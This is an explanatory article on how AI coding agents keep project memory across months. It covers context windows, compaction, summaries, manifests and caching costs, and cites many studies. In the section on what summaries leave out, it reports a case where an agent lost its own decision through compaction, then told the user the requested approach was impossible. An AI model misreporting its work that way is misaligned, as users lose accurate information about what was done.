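# Memory design for months-long AI agent projects whose only index is the conversation

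## What does it mean for the conversation to be a project's only index?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks the next step until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Some tasks take months and outgrow any single conversation, so the agent needs another way to find the project's files, decisions and running jobs. Designing its memory means choosing how it will do that. There are still few records of such projects. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes an eight-month coding project and lists a one-month study of 391 consecutive sessions among the most closely related work.

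Suppose a water authority wants forecasts of algal blooms in a reservoir, and an agent works on little else for three months. In the first weeks it downloads nine years of buoy readings, discovers that one thermometer has been drifting upwards, writes a script to correct the drift and saves the result as `data/work/buoys_fixed2.csv`. Later it trains two forecasting models and abandons one because it fails after warm winters. It also sets up a nightly job on a small rented server to fetch new readings. By the end of the third month the project has several hundred files, a live service and a dozen decisions that everything else depends on, and nobody has listed any of them.

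This does no harm at first. If an engineer asks where the corrected readings are, the agent can answer correctly because the message in which it saved the file is still in the conversation. The conversation is the project's index, the only place that links the file to its location and purpose. When the conversation is gone, the file remains on disk but that link is lost. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), which introduces a memory layer for coding agents, lists the usual consequences: in the next session, the agent re-reads source files, repeats earlier questions, re-derives the same design decisions and, at worst, retries fixes that have already failed.

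### Tokens, sessions and boundaries

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the text it can read at one time, measured in tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists a size of one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. Everything counts towards the limit: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, each message, each file the agent has opened, and the answer the model is still writing.

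Anthropic likens the context window to a working memory, distinct from the data used in training. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, and ordinary use does not change them. After three months on the reservoir project, the model has the same weights as on the first morning. Weights can in principle serve as memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) classes them as "internal" memory, together with the temporary states of a running model, and calls everything outside the model "external". An agent with fixed weights has only external memory to carry a project from one session to the next.

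The harness, the software around the model, makes the conversation seem continuous. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes in it the control loop, tool execution, the layer that reads and writes memory, and error recovery. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the loop in Pi, an open-source coding agent. The first request to the model contains the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message. The model replies with a tool call, such as one to open a file. The harness opens the file and sends a second request containing everything in the first, plus the call and the file's text. Each later request resends the whole history with the latest additions at the end. One continuous run of this loop is a session. If a session runs long enough, the history exceeds the context window and the next request returns an error.

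The work can then continue in two ways. With compaction, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with something shorter and the session continues. By default, Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged and sends the older messages to a model in a separate request, with instructions to summarise them under headings such as goal, progress and key decisions. The other way is to start again with an empty window, which is called a context reset if the harness then loads notes that someone chose for the purpose. According to a post on harness design from Anthropic, compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A reset does, but it depends on whether the outgoing agent's note holds enough for the next one to pick up the work.

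Compaction, a reset and the end of a session are all boundaries, points where the agent can no longer see earlier text directly. A bigger context window moves these boundaries further apart but does not give the agent long-term memory. Chen and colleagues use "long context" for a model that can take in a lot of text at one time, "long horizon" for a task that needs many steps, and "long-term memory" for a whole system's ability to use in one session what it learned in an earlier one. By these definitions, an agent that starts every session blank has no long-term memory, however large its window.

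### Store, index and context

The corrected readings are in a store, in this case the disk. An index is a record that they exist and where they are. The context is what the model can currently see. Until the first boundary, the chat serves as both index and context, so the difference between them is hard to see.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a system in which the store, the index and the context are separate. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window. It keeps notes on a project in a folder, one file per note, beside a file named `MEMORY.md` that has one line per note. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines of `MEMORY.md`, or the first 25 kilobytes if that limit comes sooner, and leaves each note on disk until the model opens it. The notes are the store, `MEMORY.md` is the index, and the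 loaded lines are context. A note listed on line 201 is in the store and the index, but it is not in the model's context when the session starts.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a sparser index for a system in which a controlling model directs several workers. Each worker's result is stored in a pool with an identifier, a title and a body. The controller receives the identifiers and titles, one per line, and calls a tool when it needs a body, so its context stays small as the run grows. A conversation can also keep a record of content that has been removed. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes tool-result clearing, which replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder but keeps the record of each call. If the agent read a file, for example, it can still see that it opened the file and can open it again to recover the text.

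An index can be this small because it has to carry very little information. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum an agent must remember at a given point in a task. They group together the possible histories up to that point that call for the same response to every possible later request. With N groups, the agent's memory must hold at least log₂ N bits, because with fewer, two histories that need different responses would look the same afterwards. In their example, an agent may have explored a timezone bug in any of six ways, and now only has to name the file to edit and choose between two kinds of date value. The six histories lead to four distinct answers, so two bits are enough, whatever else the agent saw. Similarly, if the reservoir project has 1,024 files and a later session only has to know which one holds the corrected readings,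 ten bits would be enough. But the calculation depends on knowing the range of later requests, which nobody knows at the moment of compaction.

Mehrotra and colleagues also distinguish between the results that later steps need (required state), the results that the memory system preserves (retained state), and the information that the agent can reach through its tools and within its budget (available state). By that definition, a file on an open disk is available even if nothing in the context points to it. It is therefore unclear why such a file should be called lost, since the agent can presumably list the folder.

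An agent can often learn enough by listing the project's folder. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that folder structure, file names and timestamps all help an agent work out what a file is for, so a well-kept disk partly serves as its own index. But a listing that includes `buoys_fixed2.csv` doesn't show that this table supersedes `buoys_final.csv` in the same folder, or why the project gave up on one of its models, and it leaves out the nightly job, which runs on another machine. Without a reason to list the folder, the agent may also never use a file that is intact and readable. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, observe that an agent that doesn't know what compaction removed has little reason to look for it.

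### One file across a boundary

On day 12 the agent runs its correction script and saves the table. The only record of this is the tool call in the conversation. On day 19 the context window fills and the harness compacts the conversation into a summary that includes the line "Sensor drift corrected; next step is the forecasting model". This is true but doesn't give the path to the corrected table. On day 60 the engineer opens a new session and asks for an analysis of water temperature by season. The agent looks in `data/raw`, finds the original downloads, discovers the drift again and writes another script to correct it.

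This is rediscovery, which means proposing or rebuilding something the project already has. The second script uses a slightly different start date for the drift, so the project now has two corrected tables that disagree. The forecasts depend on one and the seasonal analysis on the other, which does more damage than the wasted hour.

A later session can fail to find the saved table for five reasons. First, the agent may have *never recorded* the table outside the chat, either by oversight or by policy. For example, Claude Code's automatic notes leave out anything the model could derive from the code, including file paths, which is sensible as long as it is easy to look again. Decisions that can't be derived from the code are supposed to go into the notes, but the model judges case by case what is worth saving.

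A record can also exist for a time and then be *dropped*, as happened in the summary on day 19. Routine housekeeping can drop records too. Claude Code, for example, deletes old session transcripts after a retention period, though it keeps the memory files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that messages removed by compaction are recoverable only if something has stored them, so the hosted service it describes keeps an append-only log of every event outside the context window. Systems that extract facts from conversations can also lose them through bad updates. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as a loop of writing facts, managing them (add, update, delete or keep) and reading them back. A bad update can overwrite a good fact, and the loss goes unnoticed until somebody needs that fact.

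Even if the record survives, a search may fail to return it, and the table is then *not found*. *MemFail* (2026) gives an example in which the system has learned that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieves two vaguer notes, one of which mentions only "certain visits to places", and answers "maybe". The store held enough information to give the correct answer, which is no. *MemAudit* (2026) distinguishes this case from real loss by reading a store twice, once by dumping all of it and once through its normal search. Anything that appears only in the dump is still stored, but the search did not return it.

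A record can also be *found but ignored*, meaning that it reaches the context but makes no difference. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must fill in the settings of a tool call from memory, labels this "retrieved-but-unused". In Helwig's project, for example, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed, even though its design documents were in the context.

Last, the agent may act on a record that is *found but out of date*. Suppose a list does name `buoys_fixed2.csv` as the corrected table, but in week nine the agent found a second faulty thermometer and saved a new version elsewhere. The entry was true when the agent wrote it but is now stale. Claude Code stamps its notes with the time of the last change, so a reader can tell how old a note is but not whether it is still true. Helwig points out that staleness and rediscovery call for opposite habits. An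 agent should rely on its records to avoid rebuilding things, but it should check them first to avoid acting on stale ones.

Several of these failures look the same from outside, because in each one the agent corrects the readings again. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes how to tell them apart by replacing one part of the memory system at a time with a perfect substitute. The agent first answers questions with its own memory. It then answers them with perfect retrieval from the same store, and any gain must come from records that were present but not found. Finally, it answers with the right information placed directly in its context. Any further gain comes from information the system dropped, stored in an unusable form or never recorded. The remaining errors are failures to use information that was in the context.

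### The available designs

Every memory design has to settle who selects what is kept, and when. Woolford and Suzuki distinguish three approaches. A summary selects by content in advance, so it is a prediction of what will be needed in the rest of the session. A mechanical rule, such as keeping all user messages and dropping all tool outputs, also selects in advance, but without predicting what will be needed. A searchable history defers the choice until the agent has something specific to look up.

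Products differ in who controls memory. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, OpenAI's Codex lets a sub-agent consolidate memories on its own, while Google's Gemini CLI has a sub-agent propose changes for the user to review. Pi deliberately keeps nothing beyond the session.

| Design | What it keeps | Who decides what is kept | What must prompt the agent to look |
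|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The whole conversation, up to the limit | Nobody, until the window fills | Nothing, since the text is in view, though the model must still pick out the right passage |
| Summary | A short version of older messages, often with the latest ones verbatim | The model that writes the summary, under the harness's instructions | Nothing for what the summary includes; for what it omits, some other cue that more exists |
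| Searchable transcript log | Every message, tool call and result | Nobody at the time of writing; the agent selects when it searches | A sign that something relevant exists, and a query that matches it |
| Extracted memories | Short facts drawn from the conversation | A model that adds, updates and deletes entries | A search, which the harness runs automatically or the agent starts |
| Manifest | One entry per artifact, with its location | Whoever maintains the file: the agent, a person or a script | The harness loading the file, or a rule to consult it before building anything |
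| Handoff file | The state of the work and the next step | The outgoing agent, or a person | A start-up routine that opens the file |

These designs are easy to combine, and Claude Code runs several at once. They differ in what triggers them. According to He, compaction and tool-result clearing in Anthropic's developer tools start when the conversation passes a set number of tokens, while the memory tool runs only when the model calls it.

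Designers can most easily overlook the last column of the table. Woolford and Suzuki recommend no particular store there but name three things that a compacted context can include about itself: what the harness removed, how far the agent should trust what remains, and where it can recover the rest. *PROJECTMEM* goes further and separates memory that the agent must choose to read from memory that takes effect when the agent acts. In the reservoir project, a manifest in a folder would be the first kind. An example of the second would be a check that ran whenever the agent was about to write a new data-cleaning script and showed the agent the path of `buoys_fixed2.csv`.

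## Why not keep the whole project in a longer context window?

None of these designs would be necessary if the agent could keep the whole project in its context window, and windows are now large enough to make that worth considering. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, for all four current Claude models, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives up to one million, and the guide site AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 for the newer Gemini 4 models.

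### How long the histories are

Some published figures for agent histories look far larger than that. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software repair tasks. That total would fill eight windows, but it probably counts the same messages many times. Studies of agents often add up the input of every request, so a message that the harness resends fifty times counts fifty times. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) states this rule for its own totals. If the 8 million follows the same rule, each turn added about 675 tokens and the final history was near 104,000 tokens, around a tenth of a window.

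Records of ordinary use point to a similar size. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined two public collections of Claude Code and Codex sessions. The 4,265 sessions in one averaged 99,000 tokens and 84 steps, and the 14,036 in the other averaged 140,000 tokens and 87 steps.

So a context window can usually hold a day's work, but not three months of it. If the reservoir agent runs one 100,000-token session on each of 65 working days, its history totals 6.5 million tokens. The 391 sessions in the one-month study that Helwig lists would total about 39 to 55 million tokens at the averages Park and colleagues found.

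### What it costs to resend them

The harness resends the whole history with every request, so the total input grows much faster than the history does. If each turn adds k tokens, the first request carries k tokens, the second 2k and the nth nk. The total over n requests is k × n(n + 1)/2, or about kn²/2, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total input.

Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, compares resending everything with sending at most W tokens per turn, or nW over n turns. With 500 tokens a turn and a budget of 4,000, resending everything takes about 6 times as much input after 100 turns and 13 times as much after 200. Dadhich works for a company that sells a memory service, and the example makes the fixed budget look better than it would be in practice. Park and colleagues count nearly 13,000 tokens in Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions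 alone, so a coding agent could not run on 4,000.

Prompt caching makes the resending much cheaper. The provider stores the processed form of a prompt's beginning, and if the next request begins with the same text, the provider charges a lower rate for that part. For Claude Opus 5.5, *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) lists $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 for text written to the cache and $0.20 for text read from it. The table applies those prices to 900 turns of 1,000 tokens each, which would nearly fill a million-token window. It leaves out the cost of the model's output and assumes the cache never expires.

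| How the 900 turns are divided | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session of 900 turns | 405 million tokens | $1,622 | $85 |
| Two sessions of 450 | 203 million | $812 | $45 |
| Ten sessions of 90 | 41 million | $164 | $13 |

Caching cuts the cost of the single long session by about 95%, but that session still costs nearly seven times as much as the ten short ones. However, each short session starts empty, and giving it what it needs from earlier sessions adds some cost.

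The same pattern appears in real use. *TokTier* (2026) reports that the median step in one set of coding sessions reads 126,180 tokens from the cache and adds 857. Park and colleagues found that cache reads rise from 30% of the cost in the shortest real sessions to 73% in the longest. A long context also makes small mishaps expensive. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a run in which a model answered a question about a long document in its first call but couldn't save the answer because a file with that name already existed. Fixing this took five more calls, each of which included the document again, and the run used 787,000 tokens in total.

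The discount also ends when the cache expires, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists separate prices for storing text for five minutes and for an hour. An engineer who reopened the 900,000-token session the next morning would pay about $4.50 at the Opus rates to load it again. Editing an early part of the history invalidates the cache from that point on, so a harness can't keep tidying old messages without adding to the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price list doubles the input and cache rates above 272,000 input tokens, a threshold that about 70% of the calls in the 900-turn session would exceed.

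Still, $85 is not much for 900 turns of skilled work, and prices are falling. A million tokens of cache reads cost $1 on Fable 5, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $0.20 for that newer model. Cost alone would be a weak reason to break up a project that could fit in one window.

### How well models use a long input

Caching doesn't shorten the model's input, and models have not always used long inputs well. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models answered questions better when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle. In 2025 the database company Chroma found that performance fell as inputs grew longer, an effect known as context rot. Both results are for models that their developers have since replaced.

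The problem is now much smaller for plain retrieval. OpenAI uses a test called MRCR, in which a model must reproduce a particular one of several near-identical items in a long conversation. With eight such items and between 512,000 and a million tokens of text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.3%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the scores were 91.5% and 100%. The announcement has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini.

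Li and colleagues argue that failed attempts and abandoned search results left in the context also anchor whatever the model writes next. In their tests on a benchmark of hard research questions, three search agents built on open-weight models scored 5 to 9 points higher when they could replace their history with a summary at suitable moments than when they kept all of it. Some of that gain may come from having more room, because an agent that kept everything had to stop once its window was full.

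There is also some evidence that a model can stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, the model investigated a fictional server fault through a scripted conversation. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight rules on formatting and wording. Three required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". The script included a request for a full report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked that report against all eight rules.

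Some trials used three basic tools. Others added 20 long tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens, to test whether the extra text made the results worse. Gamage recorded results for each rule separately for only four models. The table shows how often those models followed one prohibition and one requirement without the added descriptions.

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
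|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results for Mistral and Qwen fit the study's title, Nemotron's fit it loosely, and Gemma's don't fit it at all. Most of the decline comes from the rule on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% at turn 5 to 53% at turn 25, but the other three prohibitions mostly held. Qwen also often missed a requirement, ending its report with the required marker in fewer than half of the trials at every depth.

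Gamage attributes the results to the policy file losing influence as other text accumulates, but they could also arise because the model copies its own earlier responses. A model that has put the incident number in ten responses has ten examples to copy, whereas avoiding bullet points leaves it nothing to copy, and a single lapse gives it a bad example. Gamage acknowledges that the design can't separate the two explanations. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every seven to ten turns for the affected models, but none of the trials tested this.

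The trials show that a model can break a rule even when it is in the context window. This is a separate problem from losing a rule through compaction, because the longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens and the policy file was in context throughout. The trials used harmless style rules and models that were not the leading ones of late 2026, so they don't establish how often a current agent would break a rule such as "never overwrite the raw buoy readings".

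### Which statement is in force?

Even if the reservoir project fit in one window and the model could find any sentence in it, the window would contain conflicting statements about which table holds the corrected readings. At different times the agent has described `buoys_final.csv`, `buoys_fixed2.csv` and the version it saved in week nine that way. Each statement was true when the agent made it, but all three now look equally valid because nobody marked the first two tables as replaced.

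MRCR questions specify which copy to find, but an engineer who asks for the corrected readings doesn't say which one, so the agent has to find every mention, put the mentions in order and work out which one still holds. The latest mention may be the wrong one, because in week eleven the engineer may have asked about `buoys_final.csv` only to compare some old results. Plans are even harder to track because people suggest changes and then drop them without saying so. An agent can also get a value wrong when it has to derive it from several messages, even with the full history in context.

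Models have made a similar mistake with instructions. OpenAI reports that its earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to steer the work as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. It says Astra is better at fitting new requirements into the existing task.

A transcript records the changes to a project but doesn't keep a summary of its current state. An agent can always work out that state from the transcript, but it has to do so again each time, and missing one change makes the result wrong. An index records the current state directly. It can also go out of date, but then there is only one entry to correct.

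Long sessions also mix several lines of work. Park and colleagues had a model label which earlier turns each step of a benchmark run depended on. Runs with fewer than 25,000 tokens of context averaged 1.3 calls at each level of the resulting dependency graph, and runs with more than 100,000 averaged 2.7, so the longer runs had more independent strands of work side by side. The agent never referred again to 36% of the tool outputs, but the harness kept every output until the run ended. In the reservoir project, the messages that settle which table is current would be scattered among others about the forecasting models and the nightly job.

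Some changes never reach the transcript. If the engineer moves a folder by hand, or the hosting company shuts down the rented server, the transcript still contains the old message that the nightly job is running. A large project may also have more than one transcript. Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, according to Anthropic, and each sub-agent has its own history.

### Fewer boundaries

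A longer window does make boundaries rarer. If the reservoir agent filled each window before starting the next, its 6.5 million tokens would cross 32 boundaries with windows of 200,000 tokens and six with windows of a million. A session of average length can then fit in one window, so the agent can still see in the afternoon the path of a table it saved that morning. To help with the remaining boundaries, OpenAI launched Astra with an experimental feature in Codex that carries notes from one window to the next and lets the model search earlier windows.

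## What is lost when a summary replaces the conversation?

Even a million-token window fills eventually, and most harnesses then replace the older messages with a summary. In benchmark tests, agents mostly finish their tasks anyway, because the files they have made are still on disk. Their knowledge of the project suffers more. Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) reports a test on real coding sessions in which the lowest scores were for knowing which files the agent had created, changed or read.

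### The procedure

Compaction begins when the history gets too close to the limit. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as C − h < T, where C is the token budget, h is the length of the history and T is a reserve. One of the paper's models had a budget of 64,000 tokens and a reserve of 10,240, so compaction began at about 54,000. The reserve equals the longest response the model may write, which leaves room for the summary. Pi checks at the end of each turn, but it also compacts mid-turn if a request overflows.

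The harness then chooses which messages to replace. Pi allows 20,000 tokens for recent messages, which Earendil says is roughly 5 to 20 turns. Li, Hou and colleagues keep only the last two turns and never separate a tool call from its result. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) replace the whole history with the summary.

A harness can get the summary by adding an instruction to the end of the existing conversation or by sending the old messages in a separate request. Adding an instruction is cheap because the provider has already cached everything before it. A separate request loses that discount but can go to any model, including a less expensive one. Pi uses a separate request and, as Woolford and Suzuki point out, leaves out the agent's reasoning.

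The new context consists of the standing instructions, the summary and any messages the harness kept. The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* also keeps the user's original request word for word. In the other two studies, the request survives only if the summary restates it, so a project can lose rules that the user set in that request.

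The agent then resumes with the summary in place of its history. The first request costs more than usual because the summary breaks the prompt cache. Pi tells the agent that a summary has replaced earlier messages. Claude Code adds that the summary was written without the most recent messages, so parts of it may be out of date. In the reservoir project, for example, the summary might list training the first forecasting model as the next step when the retained messages show that training has already begun.

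Most coding sessions end before a summary replaces the conversation. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* counts compactions in a public collection of 8,058 sessions.

| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,319 | 2,739 |
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 4.4% | 17.4% |
| Average number in those sessions | 2.28 | 4.16 |
| 99th percentile in those sessions | 12 | 37 |
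| Share that began while the agent was working, without a new user message | 67.0% | 82.5% |

The count includes only drops of at least 64,000 tokens from near a session's peak, so it excludes smaller compactions. Across all sessions, Claude averages 0.10 compactions per session and Codex averages 0.72. At those rates, the reservoir project's 65 sessions would include about 7 compactions with Claude or 47 with Codex.

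### When should the harness compact?

According to Salle and colleagues, most harnesses wait until the window is 90–95% full to compact the history. Waiting keeps the full text available for longer, but the agent must then work with a long history, which some models handle badly. In *Compressing Context*, Luan (2025) distinguishes the "fill line", where compaction starts, from the "drain line", the length to which it cuts the history. If the lines are close together, the harness compacts often and breaks the prompt cache each time, while lines that are far apart mean each compaction removes more.

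Salle and colleagues tested whether it matters how full the context window is when compaction begins. Their agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt command-line programs from working copies without the source code, and trained small language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. This is surprising, because the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest setting and two or fewer times at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored worse with early compaction, averaging 0.38 on reproducing papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards. These averages are rough estimates because they come from three papers with two runs of each.

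A harness can also compact the conversation at fixed intervals, whatever the agent is doing. Li, Zhang and colleagues, whose self-compacting search agents appeared in the previous section, describe an agent that had verified four facts that together identified a mushroom. A badly timed summary dropped those facts, and the agent guessed the wrong mushroom.

One proposal is to let the model choose when to compact the conversation. Every few tool calls, the harness asks the model whether to compact now and gives it a short list of conditions. These favour compacting after a sub-task is finished, but not when the model is stuck or halfway through a derivation. The model must quote evidence from its own history. If it decides to continue without compacting, the harness deletes the question and answer so they don't clutter the context. The table gives average accuracy and cost per question on three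 sets of difficult research questions.

| Search agent | No compaction | At 30% of the window | When the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

The list of conditions seems to account for the gain. Without it, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 41.0% when it could compact at any time, no better than at fixed intervals. The same researchers also tracked a small model's answers to competition mathematics problems through 12 summaries per problem. After a summary, the answer went from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so a summary can easily undo a correct answer.

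These experiments used only open-weight models, and the researchers acknowledge that leading models may judge the timing well without a list. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains the skill into the model, using 1,052 recorded coding runs in which a judge had corrected badly timed compactions, faulty summaries and poor next steps.

### What summaries leave out

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined coding and web-research agents and attributed about 90% of their failures after compaction to missing information. In one case, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified the correct one. The summary listed the other two as awaiting verification, and the agent never returned to the correct one. The remaining failures involved false or altered statements. One agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. Its summary changed this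 to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the code broke.

A summary can also leave out that the agent has made a decision. Woolford and Suzuki found this in a session where a user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray line breaks and spaces. The agent worked out how to do this the way the user had asked and settled on that approach, but compaction came before it had built anything. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

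The researchers restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times for each of three methods. With Pi's default summary, the agent kept to its plan about half as often as with the researchers' own method, which calls no model and keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. The agent had stated the decision outright only in its reasoning, which Pi's summariser does not receive.

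This is one case, and the researchers designed the method that did best, but the same pattern appeared with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. In a months-long project, the equivalent would be an agent that remembers two forecasting models but forgets that it rejected one.

### Factory's test

Factory's test covers a wider range of information, but the company sells one of the three methods it compared. It used 36,611 messages from software engineering sessions whose users had agreed to take part in research. At hundreds of points in those sessions, it applied all three methods to the same stretch of history and then asked the agent four kinds of question:

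- a fact, such as the original error message
- which files the agent had modified, and how
- what to do next
- what the agent and user had decided about some issue, and why

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 5 on six qualities, with the method behind each answer hidden. Factory's method keeps a summary with fixed sections, including one for files, and merges new material into it. Anthropic's method writes a new structured summary each time, usually of 7,000 to 12,000 characters. OpenAI's method produces a compressed form that people cannot read. All three removed 98.6% to 99.3% of the tokens.

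| Quality | Factory | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of technical details | 4.04 | 3.74 | 3.43 |
| Awareness of the current state | 4.01 | 3.56 | 3.64 |
| Knowledge of files created, changed or read | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| Completeness of the answer | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| Ability to continue without looking things up again | 3.80 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Following the question's format | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.92 |
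| Overall | 3.70 | 3.44 | 3.35 |

When asked which files it had modified, the agent scored 3 if it knew most of them and knew the changes well. All three methods averaged below 3, even though Factory's summary has a section for this information.

The scores may make the problem look worse than it was. In a published example, the judge took a point off an answer about the original error because it did not list all the files the agent had examined, even though the question hadn't asked for them. When the question was about files, Factory's answers scored 3.6 and OpenAI's 2.8.

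Other features of the test make the ranking hard to trust. Factory's summaries came from its live product, while the other two came from feeding the same history to the rival services. Factory describes the overall scores as unweighted averages of the six qualities, but averaging them gives different numbers, between 3.72 and 3.96, perhaps because some qualities did not apply to every answer. It also gives no margins of error for gaps of a few tenths of a point. The low scores for files are more credible than the ranking, since Factory's own method did badly too. Factory concludes that tracking files probably needs a separate index, or a harness that itself records changes to files.

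### Does the loss affect the work?

The later independent tests mostly measured whether agents finished their tasks, and showed less damage than Factory's scores might suggest. Salle and colleagues compared ordinary summaries with four alternatives, and none did reliably better. Even saving the full history to a file the agent could reread did not help. Some ways of discarding more of the history harmed particular models. When the harness removed earlier reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the other two models' scores held up. That fits Woolford and Suzuki's case, in which the only explicit record of the decision was in the reasoning.

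Salle and colleagues suggest that compaction does unusually little harm in benchmarks, because the goal never changes, no user adds requests, and the agent can recover its progress from its own files. In the reservoir project, the engineer changes the goal from time to time and explains why in the chat, and those explanations aren't on disk unless someone saves them.

Better summaries can help an agent solve more tasks, even on a benchmark that needs only about one summary per task on average. Li, Hou and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash fix software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported on GitHub, and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. It solved 49.0% with the weakest summariser, 50.5% when it wrote its own and 55.5% with the best. They then trained GLM-4.7-Flash both to do the work and to write the summaries, rewarding it only for the result of the task.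 The trained model solved 56.0%, about the same as the untrained model with the best summariser.

When summarising fails, an agent may appear to be working harder. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the requested summary was too long for the context budget, so 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed and the system fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. The system kept producing runs and rewards throughout. Yang and colleagues warn that a rise in turns could equally mean useful extra work, so developers need to check what the agent remembers before they penalise long runs.

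### What happens after many summaries?

When a session compacts more than once, each new summary usually draws on the previous one, so a detail must survive every rewrite. If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability p, the detail survives n rewrites with probability pⁿ. The values of p in this table are illustrations, since nobody has measured them for real projects.

| Number of rewrites | Share surviving if p = 0.95 | If p = 0.99 |
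|---|---|---|
| 4 (about the average for Codex sessions that compact) | 81% | 96% |
| 37 (the 99th percentile for those sessions) | 15% | 69% |
| 90 (one a day for three months) | 1% | 40% |

To keep 90% of the items through 90 rewrites, p would have to be about 0.999. But the calculation assumes that every item runs the same risk each time, which is unlikely. Suppose the summariser always keeps half of the items, such as the goal and the current step, and keeps each of the others with probability 0.9. The first rewrite still keeps 95% of the items on average, but half of them survive all 90 rewrites instead of 1%, and almost all of the others are lost. A file that matters only once every two months is probably among those lost. The formula also ignores that an agent can regain a lost item by rereading its files.

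Factory's method is designed to avoid repeated rewriting. As Luan describes it, the harness keeps a summary of everything up to a certain message. When it removes more messages, it summarises only those and merges the result into the existing summary. If merging only adds entries, each item is summarised only once, so at p = 0.95, 95% of items survive no matter how many compactions follow.

That advantage depends on the merge never dropping an entry. If a model merges by rewriting the whole list, every old entry is at risk each time, just as before. Luan's procedure also sets a maximum length for the summary, which has a similar effect. At 40 tokens per entry, for example, a 4,000-token limit allows 100 entries, but the reservoir project has several hundred files, so the merge would eventually have to shorten or remove some entries. A list without a limit avoids this, but it eventually takes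 up much of the context unless the harness keeps it in a file and loads only part.

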